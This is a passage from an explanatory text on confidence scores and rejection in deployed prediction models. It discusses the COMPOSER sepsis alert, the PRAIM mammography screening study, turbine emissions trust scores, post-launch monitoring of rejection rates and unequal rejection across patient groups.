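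Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, then studied COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. When the risk score passed a threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert. The study covered 5,065 sepsis patients in the 705 days before launch and 1,152 in the 145 days after it. Mortality after launch was 9.5%, while a statistical model of earlier trends predicted 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The fall was significant at one hospital but not at the other.

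This is evidence for the alert as a whole. The study was not randomized and had no comparison group from the same months, and the launch came with staff training and more attention to sepsis. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately in over half of the alerts, and those patients got antibiotics sooner, which makes a real benefit plausible. But the alert might have changed who counted as a sepsis patient, because the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. If this added mild cases to the count, the mortality rate would fall even if no lives were saved. Patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods, which counts against this explanation.

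Nobody compared COMPOSER with and without its rejection step. When this step returns an indeterminate result, it does not trigger an alert or send the patient to a reviewer, and the patient continues to receive ordinary care. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it is unclear how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggested, among other things, stating the reason for the result, so that a doctor who sees that data are missing could order more laboratory tests.

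A later version sends doubtful cases to a second model. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) kept the automatic alert for risk scores above 0.75. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model extracts symptoms from the clinical notes, and a separate calculation ranks the diagnoses. The alert then appears only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

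In live use on 754 emergency visits, 58.2% of this system's alerts were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. Both detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. Because both ran on the same patients, this comparison shows what the second stage adds more clearly than the mortality study did. The gain comes from information in clinical notes, which COMPOSER does not read, as well as from having a second check. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

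### Mammography software that marks the cases it is sure of

The German PRAIM study tested software that labels only the scans it rates as clearest. Radiologists still read every scan, normally two per scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it displayed a warning if a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. It left all other scans unmarked.

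With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists involved and for the software's own prediction, but other differences between the groups may remain.

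The warnings are the easiest part of the effect to trace to the software's confidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 of the 1,679 cancer diagnoses in the group that used the software. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, so the warnings added at most 204 diagnoses.

The "normal" tags are harder to judge. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 seconds on the rest, but tagged scans are probably easier to read, and the study did not time readings without the software. In the group that used the software, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal (13 per 100,000). In the other group, where they could not see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans (23 per 100,000). With so few cases, chance or differences between the groups could explain the gap,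 but it would also be expected if the tag made radiologists less attentive.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. The calculation cannot include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Three earlier studies, including the MASAI (Mammography Screening with AI) trial, also reported that screening found more cancers when AI was part of the workflow. Eisemann and colleagues note that the three studies' findings on recall rates conflicted. Results for a whole workflow cannot show how much a confidence score contributed.

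### Fifty-six gas turbines without labels

Some operators never learn whether a model's predictions were correct, whereas hospitals eventually learn many diagnoses. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) predicted nitrogen oxide emissions for 57 turbines, only one of which had emissions measurements.

Their network outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 along with each prediction. On the measured turbine, training pushes this score towards exp(−error/5), so an error of zero should get a confidence of 1 and an error of 5 units a confidence of 0.37. The team also computed two measures of uncertainty from an ensemble and each input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. Another model learned to predict the size of the error from these four signals, and the team converted its output into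 a trust score from 0 to 100.

Confidence and distance from the training data complement each other. Among the inputs closest to the training data, average confidence was 0.79 on the measured turbine but 0.59 on the unmeasured ones, a difference that distance alone would not reveal. On the unmeasured turbines, confidence leveled off near 0.47 at large distances, so distance adds information there.

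On the measured turbine, ranking predictions by confidence alone and keeping the top 10% cut the average error from 0.202 to 0.070. The full trust score rated 99% of this turbine's predictions "high", leaving only 72 examples for checking the lower ratings. It rated 45% of predictions on the other turbines "high", but those predictions had much higher average ensemble uncertainty and predicted spread than the "high" predictions on the measured turbine. Without emissions measurements from the other turbines, nobody can check whether the errors are also larger. Measuring emissions on even one more turbine would test whether the trust score works beyond the first.

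### Monitoring after launch

Operators can track some warning signs without labels. At San Diego, a dashboard compares the median of every input with limits taken from the training data. In 2021, Shashikumar and colleagues proposed tracking the share of indeterminate results each week or month and updating the model when that share changes. This would detect a change like the doubled review rate on the new thyroid images.

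Small changes in the rejection rate may be due to chance. If a system handles 1,000 inputs a week and rejects 20%, the weekly rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a move from 20% to 22% is weak evidence of a real change. A rise can also come from a broken sensor or a new file format, which an operator should rule out before changing the model. Scores may drift towards the threshold before many cross it, so their distribution can show a change before the rejection rate does. Neither measure will detect a shift that makes the model wrong more often without changing its confidence.

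Detecting a rise in errors among accepted inputs requires labels for those inputs. Reviewers already label the rejected inputs as part of their work, but an audit of only those labels can miss the rise. Suppose a system accepts 8,000 of 10,000 inputs and the error rate among them rises from 2% to 6%, while the model stays wrong on 30% of the rejected ones. An audit of rejected inputs would find no change. A random sample of 300 accepted inputs would contain about 6 errors before the rise and 18 after it. To estimate the model's overall accuracy, the auditor must weight the results from the accepted and rejected samples by each group's share of all inputs, here 80% and 20%.

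Every two weeks, Boussina and colleagues checked what share of sepsis cases COMPOSER detected and what share of its alerts were correct. They had decided in advance which levels would trigger retraining, and performance had not fallen to those levels by the time of their report.

When labels are late or unavailable, an operator can estimate accuracy from the model's scores. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, so an average of 0.93 suggests that 93% of predictions are right. This holds only if the model is still calibrated on the new data, which is uncertain after a shift. Another method sets a score threshold so that the share of held-out inputs that pass it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model is 90% accurate on those inputs, 90% of them pass. The share of new inputs that pass the same threshold is then the accuracy estimate. This method assumes that the relationship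 between score and accuracy has not changed, and the turbine study's error model makes a similar assumption.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. If a laboratory changes its definition of a malignant nodule, the model's accuracy changes but the scans and scores stay the same, so no calculation on the scores can detect the change in accuracy. The statistical guarantees described earlier depend on assumptions about shift for the same reason.

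A labelled sample from the new conditions also shows which repair is needed. If the scores still rank predictions well but their values are wrong, recalibration may be enough. It takes little data, and Sadib and colleagues used 200 images. The operator must then set the thresholds again because the old ones were based on the old scores. If the ranking has become worse, as on TN3K, recalibration can correct the probabilities but will not restore the lost accuracy. The operator then has to retrain the model, stop using it in the new setting, or send more cases to people.

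### Unequal rejection

A system may reject some kinds of patient far more often than others. In intensive care, COMPOSER rejected 25–28% of the hours from patients without sepsis but only 12–14% of the hours leading up to sepsis. This was partly by design, because separate reference sets let the team control the two rates independently and reject fewer sepsis cases.

Rejection rates can differ between groups of people without anyone intending it. A group that is rare in the training data will tend to look unfamiliar, and a group that gets fewer laboratory tests will have more missing values, which can lead COMPOSER to withhold a prediction. Whether this harms people depends on what follows a rejection, which may bring a patient an expert's attention, a longer wait or, if it only suppresses an alert, nothing.

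Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients from a common group and 100 from a rare one. A single confidence threshold accepts 90% of predictions for the common group and 60% for the rare one, and 2% of the accepted predictions in each group are wrong. The overall rejection rate is 13%, but the rate is 10% for the common group and 40% for the rare one. The clinic could lower the threshold for the rare group until it also accepts 90% of that group's predictions. But if 20% of the 30 additional predictions are wrong, the error rate among the group's accepted predictions rises from 2% to 8%.

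Groups with equal rejection rates can therefore have unequal error rates. Better data on the rare group could lower both its rejection rate and its error rate, while changing the threshold only lowers one by raising the other. To see which problem it has, a clinic needs each group's rejection rate, error rate among accepted predictions, reviewer error rate and waiting time. The clinic also needs to oversample small groups in its audits, because a random sample of 300 patients would include only about 30 from the rare group.
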